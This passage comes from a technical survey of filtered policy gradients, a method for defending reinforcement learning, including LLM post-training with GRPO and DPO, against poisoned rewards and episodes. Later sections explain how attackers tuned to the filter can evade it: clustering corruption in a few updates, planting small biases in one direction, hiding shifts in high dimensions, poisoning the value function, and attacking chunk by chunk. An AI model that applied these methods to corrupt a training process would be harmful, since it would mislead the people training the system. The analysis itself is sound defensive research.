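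If the data cover every feature direction (the condition with $\xi$ above), the Nash gap is almost proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the data cover only an equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it, the bound on the gap is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. In the second case, Nika and colleagues estimate gradients with a robust average accurate to order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, similar to SEVER's. They leave open whether the weaker coverage makes this larger bound unavoidable.

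Neither result gives a practical procedure, because computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general. For a weaker equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their actions, there is an algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time and keeps the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate. The almost linear bound also contains a factor of at least $e^H$ for episodes of $H$ steps, which exceeds 22,000 when $H = 10$.

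*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* studies a robust Q-learning method against a weaker adversary, which makes the problem easier. The method keeps a trimmed mean of the rewards for each state–action pair and rejects any estimate outside a range that narrows as data accumulate. The uncorrupted rewards need only a finite variance, as in FPG. After $T$ steps the largest error in the Q-values is of order $1/\sqrt T+\sqrt\varepsilon$. A matching lower bound shows that an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is unavoidable, which agrees with the bonus example above.

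But this result assumes that the Huber adversary can corrupt only rewards. At 1% corruption, about 1% of the rewards for each state-action pair are false, even for pairs the learner rarely visits. Under ε-contamination, the adversary could concentrate all the corruption on one rare pair and corrupt the data from every visit to it. The method also keeps a separate estimate for each pair, so it applies only to environments with finitely many states and actions.

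*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) reaches a linear rate by instead measuring corruption as the total amount $\zeta$ by which the adversary distorts the data. Its loss from corruption is of order $\zeta/n$ for $n$ episodes, which nearly matches a lower bound for linear environments. If the adversary distorts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the episodes by $B$ each, $\zeta/n$ is $\varepsilon B$. This is linear in $\varepsilon$ but also grows with $B$, so the bound gives no protection against the unlimited false rewards that FPG can handle.

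| Learner | Honest data | What the adversary can falsify | What the data must cover | Corruption term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPG | Rewards with finite variance | Anything in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes | What the best policy visits | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ |
| Performative retraining | Bounded rewards | Rewards and next states in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of samples | Every state–action pair | $\sqrt\varepsilon$, as distance from a stable policy |
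| Multi-agent learning from preferences | Preference labels | Anything in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of samples | Every feature direction | Almost $\varepsilon$ |
| Multi-agent learning from preferences | Preference labels | Anything in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of samples | An equilibrium and single-agent deviations | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ |
| Robust Q-learning | Rewards with finite variance | Rewards at random steps | Every state–action pair | $\sqrt\varepsilon$, as error in the Q-values |

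None of these results transfers directly to FPG's setting, where rewards are heavy-tailed, feature coverage is incomplete and the adversary chooses his episodes. However, Nika and colleagues report that, for a single agent learning from corrupted preferences, subgradient methods gave $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and a primal–dual method then improved this to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The same improvement may be possible for filtered policy gradients. The bonus example rules out anything better than $\sqrt\varepsilon$ unless honest rewards have lighter tails than FPG's theory assumes.

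## Building the filter into a neural-network learner

The FPG theory assumes Q-values that are linear in a fixed list of features, and few control problems come with such a list. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built the filter into TRPO, which uses a neural network as the policy, and named the result FPG-TRPO.

TRPO limits how far one update can change the robot's behaviour by capping the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new policies. According to OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, small differences in a network's parameters can make very large differences to performance, so a single bad step can ruin a policy. The FPG experiments set the cap at 0.01. For a single motor torque drawn from a Gaussian of fixed spread, this allows the mean to move by up to 0.14 standard deviations per update.

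### One update, step by step

1. The learner runs the current policy for 25,000 time steps.
2. It estimates the advantage $\hat A_i$ of the action at each time step $i$. A second network, the value function, predicts the return from each state. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the amounts by which the following steps turn out better or worse than predicted, with weights that fall by 3.5% per step. About half of the total weight lies on the first 20 steps.
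3. It computes and stores $g_i = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$ for every time step.
4. It solves $\hat F x = \hat g$, where $\hat F$ is the average of $g_i g_i^\top$ and $\hat g$ the average of $g_i\hat A_i$. The solver is conjugate gradient, which multiplies vectors by $\hat F$ repeatedly and never inverts it. The solution $x$ is the weight vector that best predicts the advantages from the $g_i$.
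5. It computes the residual $r_i = (g_i^\top x - \hat A_i)\,g_i$, which is half the gradient of that time step's squared prediction error. It then finds the direction $v$ in which the residuals vary most and gives each time step the outlier score $(r_i^\top v)^2$.
6. It removes the highest-scoring time steps, a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the original batch, and returns to step 4. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ each round removes 125 time steps, so four rounds remove 500. It then solves for $x$ one last time.
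7. It moves the policy along $x$ by the largest step the KL cap allows, then halves that step up to ten times, until the surviving data show an improvement within the cap.
8. It fits the value function to the surviving data.

The method adds scoring, removal and refitting to otherwise ordinary TRPO, so an operator could later replace the filter with a better one without changing the rest.

The full step in item 7 is $\sqrt{2D/(x^\top\hat g)}\;x$, with $D = 0.01$. If every advantage is multiplied by 1,000, so are $x$ and $\hat g$, but the square root is divided by 1,000 and the step stays the same. A very large false reward can therefore turn TRPO's step in the wrong direction but can't lengthen it beyond the cap. In the theory, the limit $W$ on the regression weights has a similar purpose.

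Filtering the batch once and reusing the remaining data also keeps corrupted data out of the line search and the value function. If the line search used the whole batch, corrupted advantages would affect which steps count as improvements. A value function fitted to corrupted returns would distort the advantages in the next update, even if that update used only uncorrupted episodes.

*EasyPPO* (2026) describes a drawback of training both the policy and the value network only on data that pass the filter. Some programs that train language models with PPO discard responses that hit the length limit. If they discard these responses for both networks, the learner maximises the reward of responses that finish, and nothing directly discourages it from running over the limit. Training the value network on every response restores the incentive to stay within the limit.

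The same can happen to a robot. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 in 98% of cases and leads to a fall, with a reward of −1,000, in the other 2%. Its true average reward is −10.2, but if the filter removes every fall from both networks' training data, the average appears to be 10. The remedy from *EasyPPO*, training the value function on the whole batch, would be risky here because the value function would also learn from the false rewards.

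### Where the program departs from the theory

The theory's filter stops when the variance falls below a threshold. FPG-TRPO instead always removes a fixed share of the data, which biases the update even when the data are clean and requires the operator to supply an upper limit on $\varepsilon$. The practical advantage of a fixed share is that it depends only on how the scores rank, which doesn't change when they all grow by the same factor. A threshold would need continual adjustment during training, because a Gaussian policy's gradients grow in inverse proportion to its standard deviation. The scores scale with the square of the gradients, so they rise about elevenfold as the standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.3.

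FPG-TRPO also filters individual time steps, while the theory takes one sample from each episode and filters those samples. The difference matters when episodes are long. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which includes tests on Half-Cheetah, gives about 1,000 time steps per episode. At that length, a batch of 25,000 steps holds 25 episodes, so one false episode makes up 4% of the batch. The filter removes only 2% of the steps, so at least half of the false ones remain. If each episode has a 1% chance of being false, about 22% of updates contain at least one false episode.

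The 2% cut therefore often doesn't provide a twofold safety margin, even though it is twice $\varepsilon$. It works better while a walking robot still falls over quickly, because its episodes are short. If each episode lasts 50 steps, a batch holds 500 episodes, and five false ones account for 250 time steps, well within the cut. Removing whole episodes instead would require either a cut of at least 4% in a batch of 25 episodes or a larger batch.

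The filter can also fail when the network has more parameters than the batch has time steps, because the regression in step 4 then has more unknowns than data points. An exact solution would usually predict every advantage perfectly, including the false ones. All the residuals would be zero, so the filter could not rank them.

FPG-TRPO avoids this by adding a damping term $\lambda = 0.1$ to the diagonal of $\hat F$, a standard way to stabilise TRPO. Take a false time step whose gradient has no direction in common with any other. After the damped regression, the share of its advantage left in the prediction error is

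$$\frac{n\lambda}{n\lambda+\|g_i\|^2}=\frac{2{,}500}{2{,}500+\|g_i\|^2}.$$

If the squared length of $g_i$ is 1,000, the share is 71%, and the false step stands out. The share falls to 2.4% if the squared length is 100,000. Since gradients grow as the policy becomes less random, a false reward could become harder to find late in training. The experiments used the same damping throughout, so they don't show how much this matters.

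Finally, the Q-values may not be linear in $g_i$, and the $g_i$ change with every update. SEVER's guarantee for a single regression can still apply, because step 4 is a linear regression even though the policy is a neural network. But the argument that a good regression leads to a good final policy no longer holds.

### The experiments on six simulated bodies

Zhang and colleagues compared FPG-TRPO with plain TRPO on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The plots in Zhang's thesis give the length of training for each:

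| Simulated bodies | Updates | Time steps in total |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, Hopper | 200 | 5 million |
| Walker2d, Half-Cheetah | 500 | 12.5 million |
| Ant, Humanoid | 1,000 | 25 million |

Zhang and colleagues applied the flip-and-multiply attack to 1% of episodes. For each learner, they tried $\delta$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 and kept the value that did the most damage. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

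Plain TRPO failed on all the bodies at a multiplier of $\delta = 64$, though on Humanoid it tolerated multipliers of 1, 2 and 4. Under attack, FPG-TRPO did as well on every body as TRPO did without an attack. At $\delta = 100$, where plain TRPO had trained the half-cheetah to run backward, FPG-TRPO trained it to run forward.

The filter found a larger share of the false data as $\delta$ grew on every body. A simple calculation gives the same pattern. It assumes that honest residuals follow a Gaussian along one direction, false residuals are honest ones multiplied by $-\delta$, 1% of the time steps are false, and the filter removes the most extreme 2% in a single round.

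| Multiplier $\delta$ | Share of false time steps removed | Largest bias the rest can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $0.023\sigma$ |
| 2 | 24% | $0.018\sigma$ |
| 4 | 54% | $0.011\sigma$ |
| 16 | 87% | $0.003\sigma$ |
| 64 | 97% | $0.001\sigma$ |

A corrupted time step survives only if its residual is no more extreme than those of the clean time steps the filter keeps, here about $2.5\sigma$. With a larger multiplier, fewer corrupted steps survive, and those that do are no more extreme. The attack that does the most harm to plain TRPO is therefore the easiest to filter, and plain TRPO can withstand the attacks that get past the filter. This would explain why FPG-TRPO did well at every $\delta$, but the experiment also suits the filter, because a cleverer attacker wouldn't use one multiplier for everything.

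The comparison also omits a defence that clips rewards to their normal range. A reward 64 times its usual size is easy to spot without computing a gradient, so clipping might have protected TRPO just as well. The results show that the filter works against this attack, but not that defending against it requires gradients and singular vectors.

The better evidence for gradient scores comes from supervised learning, where Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER against rival filters. With 1% of a spam dataset corrupted, SEVER had a test error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other methods and 3% on clean data. The false data often had a lower loss than the real data, so removing the samples that the model fitted worst didn't work. Nobody has shown that false episodes in a control task would behave the same way.

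Several conditions of the experiment were also favourable. The attack changed only rewards, although the theory also allows false next states. The corrupted share was always 1%, and the default cut assumes that $\varepsilon$ is correct, so the results don't cover cases where the operator's guess is too low. Three seeds are enough to distinguish success from complete failure, but not to detect a loss of a few percent. Independent checks are scarce. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark of robust reinforcement learning methods, uses TRPO only as the base of a different algorithm, so it doesn't test FPG-TRPO.

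### What the filter costs

FPG-TRPO stores one gradient for every time step. With 25,000 time steps and a policy of 100,000 parameters, that is 2.5 billion numbers, or 10 GB at four bytes each, which fits on a single graphics card. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a modest language model, such as the 9-billion-parameter one in the *EasyPPO* experiments, would need 90,000 times as much for the same number of time steps.

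| Policy | Gradients stored | Size of one gradient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 100,000 parameters | 25,000 time steps | 0.4 MB | 10 GB |
| Language model, 9 billion parameters | 25,000 tokens | 36 GB | 900 TB |
| The same, one gradient per response | 1,024 responses | 36 GB | 37 TB |

Zhang and colleagues recognised the problem and listed a more efficient method among their open questions. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) goes further and rules out, for large models, a family of filters that, like SEVER, remove outliers along the direction of greatest variance, because they need memory of order $d^2$ for $d$ parameters. For the robot policy, a $d\times d$ covariance matrix would take 40 GB, and decomposing it would take on the order of $nd^2$ operations for $n$ gradients, or 250 trillion.

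But the filter needs only the direction of greatest variance, which power iteration can find without forming the covariance matrix. The learner starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the covariance, which magnifies the component along the top direction more than any other. Each multiplication takes about 10 billion operations for the robot policy. If the variance in the top direction is ten times that in any other, five multiplications bring the vector to within about 0.3% of that direction. Convergence is slow when no direction stands out, but in that case there is no conspicuous group of outliers to remove.

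The learner doesn't have to store the individual gradients either. Each residual is the gradient $g_i$ multiplied by a number, $e_i = g_i^\top x - \hat A_i$. Apart from centring, multiplying a vector $v$ by the covariance therefore takes two operations. The first computes $c_i = g_i^\top v$ for every time step, which standard automatic-differentiation software can do with one forward-mode pass through the network. The second adds up $e_i^2 c_i\,g_i$, which the software can do with one backward pass. TRPO's conjugate gradient step already uses products of this kind.

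For the language model, this cuts the memory from 900 TB to a few vectors of 36 GB each, but it makes each update slower. Four rounds of five multiplications add 20 forward and 20 backward passes over the batch, plus those for refitting, to an update that might otherwise need only one or a few. The extra time is manageable for a small robot policy but substantial for a language model.

The filter can shrink the gradients by *random projection* before scoring them. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) uses random projection to filter model updates from many machines. It projects each update onto a number of dimensions proportional to $\log d$, then runs power iteration on the shorter vectors. With 500 numbers per gradient, the robot's 10 GB of gradients shrinks to 50 MB.

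Random projection roughly preserves the distances between gradients, but it can still hide outliers. Suppose the honest gradients vary equally in all 100,000 directions, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each. Projecting them onto 500 dimensions keeps the total variance about the same, so the variance in each dimension rises to about $200\sigma^2$. A group of outliers then has to lie about 14 times ($\sqrt{200}$) further away to stand out as clearly as before. The effect is small if the honest gradients vary mainly in a few hundred directions, which an operator can check on trusted data.

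Another shortcut is to score each sample by its *last-layer gradient* alone, which the learner can compute from the forward pass. If the last layer turns 64 hidden values into 17 motor torques, each gradient has 1,088 numbers, and the gradients for the whole batch take about 110 MB. A false reward multiplies a time step's gradient by the same factor in every layer, so the flip-and-multiply attack should be visible in the last layer's gradients. An attacker who also controls the states could look for samples whose gradients do harm mainly in the earlier layers.

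The saving is smaller for a language model because its final layer is so large. With 4,000 hidden values and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that layer has 600 million parameters, so each gradient takes 2.4 GB. The learner could instead use the gradient with respect to the 4,000 hidden values, which takes 400 MB for 25,000 tokens.

A *streaming* method reads the gradients one at a time and keeps a running summary of the top directions, then reads them again to compute the scores. A summary of 50 vectors takes 20 MB for the robot but 1.8 TB for the language model, so streaming solves the problem only for networks of moderate size. These shortcuts could plausibly replace the exact calculation, but the FPG experiments give no evidence on how well any of them works in a policy-gradient learner.

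### PPO and SAC

Zhang and colleagues also left open whether the filter could protect PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which are more widely used. PPO doesn't solve a regression, so there are no residuals to score, and a filter would have to score the raw terms $\hat A_i g_i$ instead. It would be natural to filter once per batch, before PPO starts its repeated gradient steps, because each of those steps uses a small random portion of the batch, and 2% of a portion of 64 time steps is only about one time step.

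In the closest published experiment, Garg and colleagues replaced PPO's average gradient with a robust estimate, the geometric median of means (GMOM), instead of filtering out outliers. GMOM splits the samples into groups, averages the gradients within each group, and takes the point with the smallest total distance to those averages. PPO with GMOM in place of three of its clipping rules matched standard PPO on a set of MuJoCo tasks with less tuning. GMOM also requires storing only one gradient per group.

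Garg and colleagues designed GMOM for naturally heavy-tailed gradients, not for data corrupted by an attacker. One extreme sample can ruin its group's average, so GMOM needs most groups to be clean. If 64 time steps are split into eight groups and each step has a 1% chance of being false, half or more of the groups contain a false step only about 0.2% of the time. If the learner instead split a full batch of 25,000 steps into eight groups, with 250 false steps scattered through the batch, every group would contain about 31 false steps. GMOM can therefore protect against a constant corrupted fraction only when the groups are small.

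In SAC, observed rewards affect the policy only through Q-value networks, which SAC trains on stored experience. It then adjusts the policy to choose actions those networks rate highly, so a filter would have to act on the Q-value regression. Storing experience also makes corruption more persistent. If the memory holds a million time steps and the learner draws a random sample of 256 for each new step, it uses each false reward about 256 times before discarding it. But the learner could also rescore old data as its estimates improve and permanently delete false steps, which FPG-TRPO can't do because it discards each batch after one update.

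### Language-model training

The filter looks easier to add to GRPO, which has no value network to protect. *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives that each response's contribution to GRPO's gradient is proportional to its advantage, so an outlier score would grow with the square of the advantage. As in the door example, this is a problem when successes are rare. If only one response in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is 15 times that of each wrong response in absolute value. If other factors are equal, its score is then about 225 times theirs, and the filter would remove the correct response first.

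Most of what the model can learn from hard prompts comes from these lone successes. According to *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), GRPO's updates on such prompts are noisy because the contribution of success often comes from a single response.

Other GRPO variants select responses for the opposite reason. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) prunes responses that add little information or have the same advantage as others, and keeps a varied set. This saves computation, but if 1% of the responses are false and unusual, discarding half of the ordinary ones raises the false share to about 2%. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) instead limits extreme values in the advantages and in the weights of whole responses before computing any gradients. This takes almost no computation and keeps every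 response, but it can't detect a group of false responses whose advantages are normal and whose gradients all point the same way.

A fixed cut like FPG-TRPO's appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses labelled better and worse. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) analyses a method that scores $N$ pairs, removes the $K$ with the highest scores and trains on the rest. On clean data, the bias from trimming scales as $K/N$. Under attack, the error from surviving flipped labels depends on the $(K+1)$-st largest score rather than the largest in the dataset. Survivors can do little damage in the table of multipliers above for the same reason. The result bounds how far training can drift from clean DPO but doesn't establish that trimming beats other defences.

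Many GRPO systems have less need for a filter. According to *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), an attacker has no preference labels to falsify if one trusted operator generates the responses and scores them with a fixed rule. The exception is decentralised training, in which many computers generate responses and exchange them as text.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes attacks on such a system in mathematics and coding tasks. Malicious computers shared poisoned responses, and some attacks succeeded 100% of the time after as few as 50 training iterations. The paper proposes two defences, which filter text rather than gradients. One checks how probable each response is under the model that supposedly wrote it, and the other uses a second language model to judge it. The defences stopped every attack except one that made responses needlessly long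 but kept them correct.

The probability check needs a forward pass but no stored gradients, so it avoids the memory problem. It works because every participant is supposed to use the same known model, so the operator can check each response against that model. A robot's operator has no such reference for a reward or a next state that someone else reports.

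## How the filter fails and how to test it

The FPG experiments used very large false rewards spread over all of training, which the filter detects easily. An attacker who knows the filter can instead concentrate false episodes in a few updates, keep them too moderate to stand out, or target the value function. Even without these tactics, the filter can miss a large shared error when the network has many more parameters than the batch has samples.

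### Too many false episodes in one update

Training on Half-Cheetah takes 500 updates of 25 episodes each, or 12,500 episodes, so an adversary limited to 1% of them can corrupt 125. If it corrupts five episodes in each of 25 updates, a fifth of the data in those updates is corrupted, and the other 475 updates are clean. FPG-TRPO always removes 2% of the time steps in a batch. In a corrupted update, it can remove at most 500 of the 5,000 corrupted time steps, and the other 4,500 make up 18% of the remaining data. The breakdown point of this version is therefore in effect 2% of a batch.

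The randomised rule in the theory has no fixed cut-off and fails more gradually. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the samples is corrupted and sits at one point, far from a tight cluster of honest samples. The batch average lies a fraction $\rho$ of the way from the cluster to the false point, so honest scores are proportional to $\rho^2$ and false scores to $(1-\rho)^2$. The rule draws its cut-off uniformly at random and removes the whole batch if the cut-off lands below the honest scores. The probability of this in one pass is $(\rho/(1-\rho))^2$, which is 0.01% at 1% corruption, 0.4% at 6.25% (the limit of the proof), and 18% at 30%. At 50% corruption the two groups have equal scores, so the rule is certain to remove the whole batch.

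An attacker can also choose which updates to poison. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) describes an attacker who may alter the data in at most $C$ updates, and only by a limited amount each time. At every update, the attacker compares the policy the learner would adopt from the true data with the one it would adopt from the poisoned data, and attacks if the difference ranks high among those seen so far. For example, with ten attacks left and 100 updates to go, the attacker poisons the data if the difference is in the top tenth. Against four policy-gradient learners without a filter, this method lowered rewards more than the same poison at random updates in almost all cases. It also worked, though less well, when the attacker had to guess the learner's parameters.

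TRPO's KL cap gives the operator some time to react. For a single torque with a fixed spread, ten hijacked updates in a row can move the mean by at most 1.4 standard deviations. A burst of large false rewards usually leaves the variance high after filtering, and the return on a trusted machine drops soon afterwards. The operator can keep copies of the policy to restore and skip any update whose variance stays far above normal. An attacker could exploit this rule by placing one conspicuous episode in each update, but 125 false episodes would force the learner to skip only a quarter of the 500 updates.

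### Small errors in the same direction

A moderate false episode passes the filter and shifts one update only slightly, but repeated shifts matter because sampling noise averages out over many updates and a constant bias doesn't. For Gaussian data, a 2% cut lets through a bias of at most $0.023\sigma$. With 100 episodes per update, even a bias of that size outweighs the noise after about 19 updates.

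Suppose pushing off is worth 10 and shuffling 9.8, but 1% of push-offs are falsely estimated at −20. The average estimate for pushing off falls to 9.7. The variance of those estimates rises by about a tenth, so a filter that acts only when the variance more than doubles removes nothing. With a step size of 0.5, the probability of pushing off falls from 50% to 48.8% after one update and to 0.7% after 100.

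The loss per decision stays small, because the attacker can reverse a choice only when the true difference between the options is smaller than the bias. Here the robot loses 0.2. But if the attacker can bias every decision by up to 0.3, the losses can add up to $0.3/(1-\gamma)$, which is 3 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 60 at $\gamma = 0.995$. The regret lemma also limits the harm, since it bounds the average gap by the average error, however many updates there are. The parameters have no such bound where the true gradient is close to zero, as it is before the robot has ever reached the door. Nothing opposes the bias there, so the policy drifts for as long as the attack lasts.

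No single update looks unusual under this attack, so the operator has to compare data across updates. If trusted machines supply another 100 episodes for each update, the difference between the trusted and untrusted averages has a standard error of $0.14\sigma$ in any one direction. Averaging the difference over 100 updates reduces the standard error to $0.014\sigma$, small enough to reveal a bias of $0.03\sigma$. The operator must pick the direction in advance, for example one that favours a behaviour an attacker might want.

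Clipping rewards helps more here than a stricter filter would. The robot's true rewards are never negative, so clipping at zero turns the false estimate of −20 into 0. The bias shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, and pushing off keeps the higher average, 9.9 against 9.8.

### More parameters than samples

The filter computes the direction in which the gradients vary most. With few samples in very many dimensions, some direction will have large variance by chance, which can mask a real shift caused by corrupted data.

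Take $n$ gradients that vary equally in all $d$ directions, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each, and move a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them by $D\sigma$ in one common direction. Now compute the dot product of every pair. For two honest samples it is random, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt d\,\sigma^2$. For two false samples it also contains $D^2\sigma^2$ from the shared shift. The $n\times n$ table of dot products is therefore noise plus a raised block for the false pairs, and that block on its own has an eigenvalue of $\varepsilon n D^2\sigma^2$. The random entries have a largest eigenvalue of about $2\sqrt{nd}\,\sigma^2$. A standard result of random-matrix theory, the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, says that the block shows in the top direction once its eigenvalue exceeds half of that, so the condition is

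$$\varepsilon D^2 > \sqrt{d/n}.$$

Below this limit, the top singular direction is almost unrelated to the shift, so the filter removes samples more or less at random. The bias that can stay hidden is $\varepsilon D\sigma = \sigma\sqrt\varepsilon\,(d/n)^{1/4}$. At 1% corruption:

| Gradients | Samples | Dimensions | Smallest visible shift | Hidden bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot policy, last layer only | 25,000 | 1,088 | $4.6\sigma$ | $0.05\sigma$ |
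| Robot policy, all parameters | 25,000 | 100,000 | $14\sigma$ | $0.14\sigma$ |
| Larger network | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | $56\sigma$ | $0.56\sigma$ |
| Language model | 1,024 | 9 billion | $545\sigma$ | $5.4\sigma$ |

The robot rows are optimistic because time steps from the same episode aren't independent. For the larger network, the sampling error along the attacked direction is $0.03\sigma$, and the hidden bias is about 18 times as large. Checking the length of each gradient doesn't help much either. An uncorrupted gradient in this network has a length of about $1{,}000\sigma$, and a shift of $56\sigma$ in one direction lengthens it by less than 0.2%.

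FPG's guarantee has the same problem in its sampling term, $\sqrt{d\log d/M}$. With a million features and 1,000 episodes, this term is about 118, while $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 1.4 billion episodes per update.

Real policy gradients probably don't vary equally in all directions. The states in a batch resemble one another, and every gradient passes through the same few motor outputs, so most of the variance may lie in a small number of directions. If the variance were spread equally over 200 directions, the limit for 1,000 samples would fall from $56\sigma$ to $6.7\sigma$, and the hidden bias would fall to $0.07\sigma$.

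Uneven variance can also help an attacker avoid detection, though. Suppose the honest gradients have a variance of $100\sigma^2$ in one direction and $\sigma^2$ in the others. A shift along a lower-variance direction makes it the top direction only when the shift adds about $99\sigma^2$ of variance there. At 1% corruption, that permits a bias as large as $\sigma$.

The MuJoCo results don't settle which effect is stronger. Multiplying rewards by 64 makes the false gradients much longer, so they score highly along almost any direction, including one that arose by chance. An operator can measure the detection limit by adding a common vector to 1% of the gradients from a trusted batch and increasing the vector's length until the filter starts to remove the altered samples. In ordinary training, the warning signs are that the top singular value is barely above the second and that the returns of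 the removed episodes look like a random draw from the batch. Larger batches help slowly, because the hidden bias falls only as $n^{-1/4}$. Scoring last-layer gradients lowers the detection limit, but only for shifts that appear in that layer.

### A poisoned value function

FPG-TRPO computes every advantage before it filters, so a value function distorted by earlier false returns gives honest episodes wrong advantages.

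Suppose the states that follow a push-off have a true value of 100, and the value function is wrong by $c$ there and correct everywhere else. If the robot stays in those states, and the discount and GAE weights are those of the FPG experiments, the advantage of pushing off is wrong by about $0.86c$. If 1% of the returns from those states are flipped and multiplied by 64, and no filter removes them, the fitted value falls from 100 to 35, and the advantage of an uncorrupted push-off falls by about 56. Every uncorrupted push-off has the same error, so none of them is an outlier. An error of $c$ in all states is much less harmful, because it shifts every advantage by about a seventh of $c$ and so does not favor one action over another.

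Fitting the value function to the filtered batch protects it only partly. When a Gaussian policy takes an action close to its mean, the gradient of the log-probability is close to zero, so the time step gets a low outlier score even if its reward is extreme. The value function's loss has no such factor, so the false return counts at full weight. In a simple model with one torque, the share of false time steps that pass the filter is proportional to $1/\delta$ and their false returns are proportional to $\delta$. These effects cancel, so at 1% corruption these steps shift the fitted values by about 2% of a normal return for any large multiplier $\delta$. An attacker who sees each action before falsifying its reward might do more damage by waiting for actions near the mean, but a false reward also changes the advantages of earlier steps, which makes the episode harder to hide.

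Poisoned values may also help to explain why plain TRPO failed on Half-Cheetah. If false episodes arrive at random, 78% of 25-episode batches contain none, and the KL cap stops a bad update from taking a bigger step than a good one, so bad updates alone should slow learning rather than prevent it. But a single false episode at $\delta = 64$ changes a batch's average return from $R$ to $-1.6R$, and a value function fitted to that batch distorts the updates that follow. Giving TRPO a value function trained on clean data would show how much this distortion contributes to the failure.

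Sun and colleagues exploit the same weakness. They observe that a poisoned learner's value network usually fits the true values of its policy poorly, because the learner never receives the true episodes. Their attacker has those episodes, so he can train an accurate value network and use it to choose the false data that should lower the return most.

A sign of this failure is that the value function predicts the surviving data well but trusted episodes badly. One remedy is to clip the returns used to train the value function to the range that uncorrupted rewards allow. Another is to refit the value function after filtering, recompute the advantages, and filter again. A third is to set λ to 1 in GAE, so that the weights fall only with the discount. The value function is then only a baseline, which can add noise to the gradient but can't bias it. This setting increases variance on clean data.

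### What attackers tuned to a filter have achieved

The clearest evidence that attackers can evade outlier filters comes from supervised learning. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked linear classifiers protected by five filters, which scored data by distance from the class average, distance to neighbours, training loss and similar measures. The filters stopped all the existing attacks they tried, but attacks designed to evade the filters succeeded with 3% poisoned data, raising the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

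The attack worked for two reasons. The attacker placed poisoned points close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. He also began by choosing a bad classifier, with low training error and high test error, and then looked for points that would lead the learner to it while satisfying every filter's rule. The poisoned points had a low loss under the resulting classifier, as was also the case in SEVER's own spam tests. An equivalent attack on FPG would use false episodes in states that uncorrupted episodes rarely reach. The false episodes could dominate the regression there, which would leave them with small residuals and low scores. The result is a reason for concern about SEVER but does not test it, because the only one of the five filters that used singular vectors removed points lying outside the main directions of the features, whereas SEVER scores gradients along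 their top direction.

*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) describes an attack on filters that remove vectors along the direction of greatest variance. In low dimensions, the attack produces a bias of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, as large as the theory permits. In high dimensions, computing that direction is slow, so practical versions of these filters cut each gradient into short chunks and filter each chunk separately. This lets the attacker add a separate bias to every chunk. A million parameters make 1,000 chunks of 1,000, and a bias of $0.1\sigma$ in each chunk adds up to a vector of length $3.2\sigma$.

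With 20% of the vectors corrupted, the accuracy of several models fell from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks reduced it by less than 5%. That corruption rate is 20 times the rate in the FPG experiments. FPG-TRPO processes the whole gradient at once, so the chunking attack doesn't apply to it, although the low-dimensional one might. Splitting the gradient to save memory would make it vulnerable to the chunking attack, which is the stronger of the two.

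Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much more damage a learned attack does than a random one. They used a bandit problem, which has a single state, with five actions and 500 choices. The attacker can add a fixed offset to each action's reward at 40% of the steps, and learns the offsets by trial and error. One defence, which estimates each action's reward with a trimmed mean, lost 15.8 units of reward without an attack, 31.8 with random offsets, and 82.5 with offsets learned against it. Thompson sampling, a standard method with no defence, lost 94.3 to an attacker trained against it. Testing the trimmed mean with only random offsets would have greatly understated how much it can lose under attack.

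A trimmed mean can fail in this way even when it removes every false value. Suppose the attacker pushes 40% of the best action's rewards below all the honest ones. Trimming 40% from each end removes all the false rewards, but also the highest two thirds of the honest ones. In this bandit, the average of the remaining third is about 0.33 too low, while the best action leads the second-best by only about 0.17 on average.

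Plain NPG was more robust in the same paper's small grid world, where the attacker could change a reward by at most 1. Its return was 241.7 without an attack and 228.9 under an attacker trained against it, in line with the theory for bounded rewards. However, that attacker trained for only five rounds, compared with 300 for those used against the transformer-based learners.

None of these studies tested FPG's filter, and apparently no one has published a test of FPG against an attacker tuned to it. Zhang and colleagues did adapt their attack to each learner, but only by choosing $\delta$ from seven values.

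### A test protocol

An operator who wants to rely on the filter has to run such a test. All returns should come from the uncorrupted environment.

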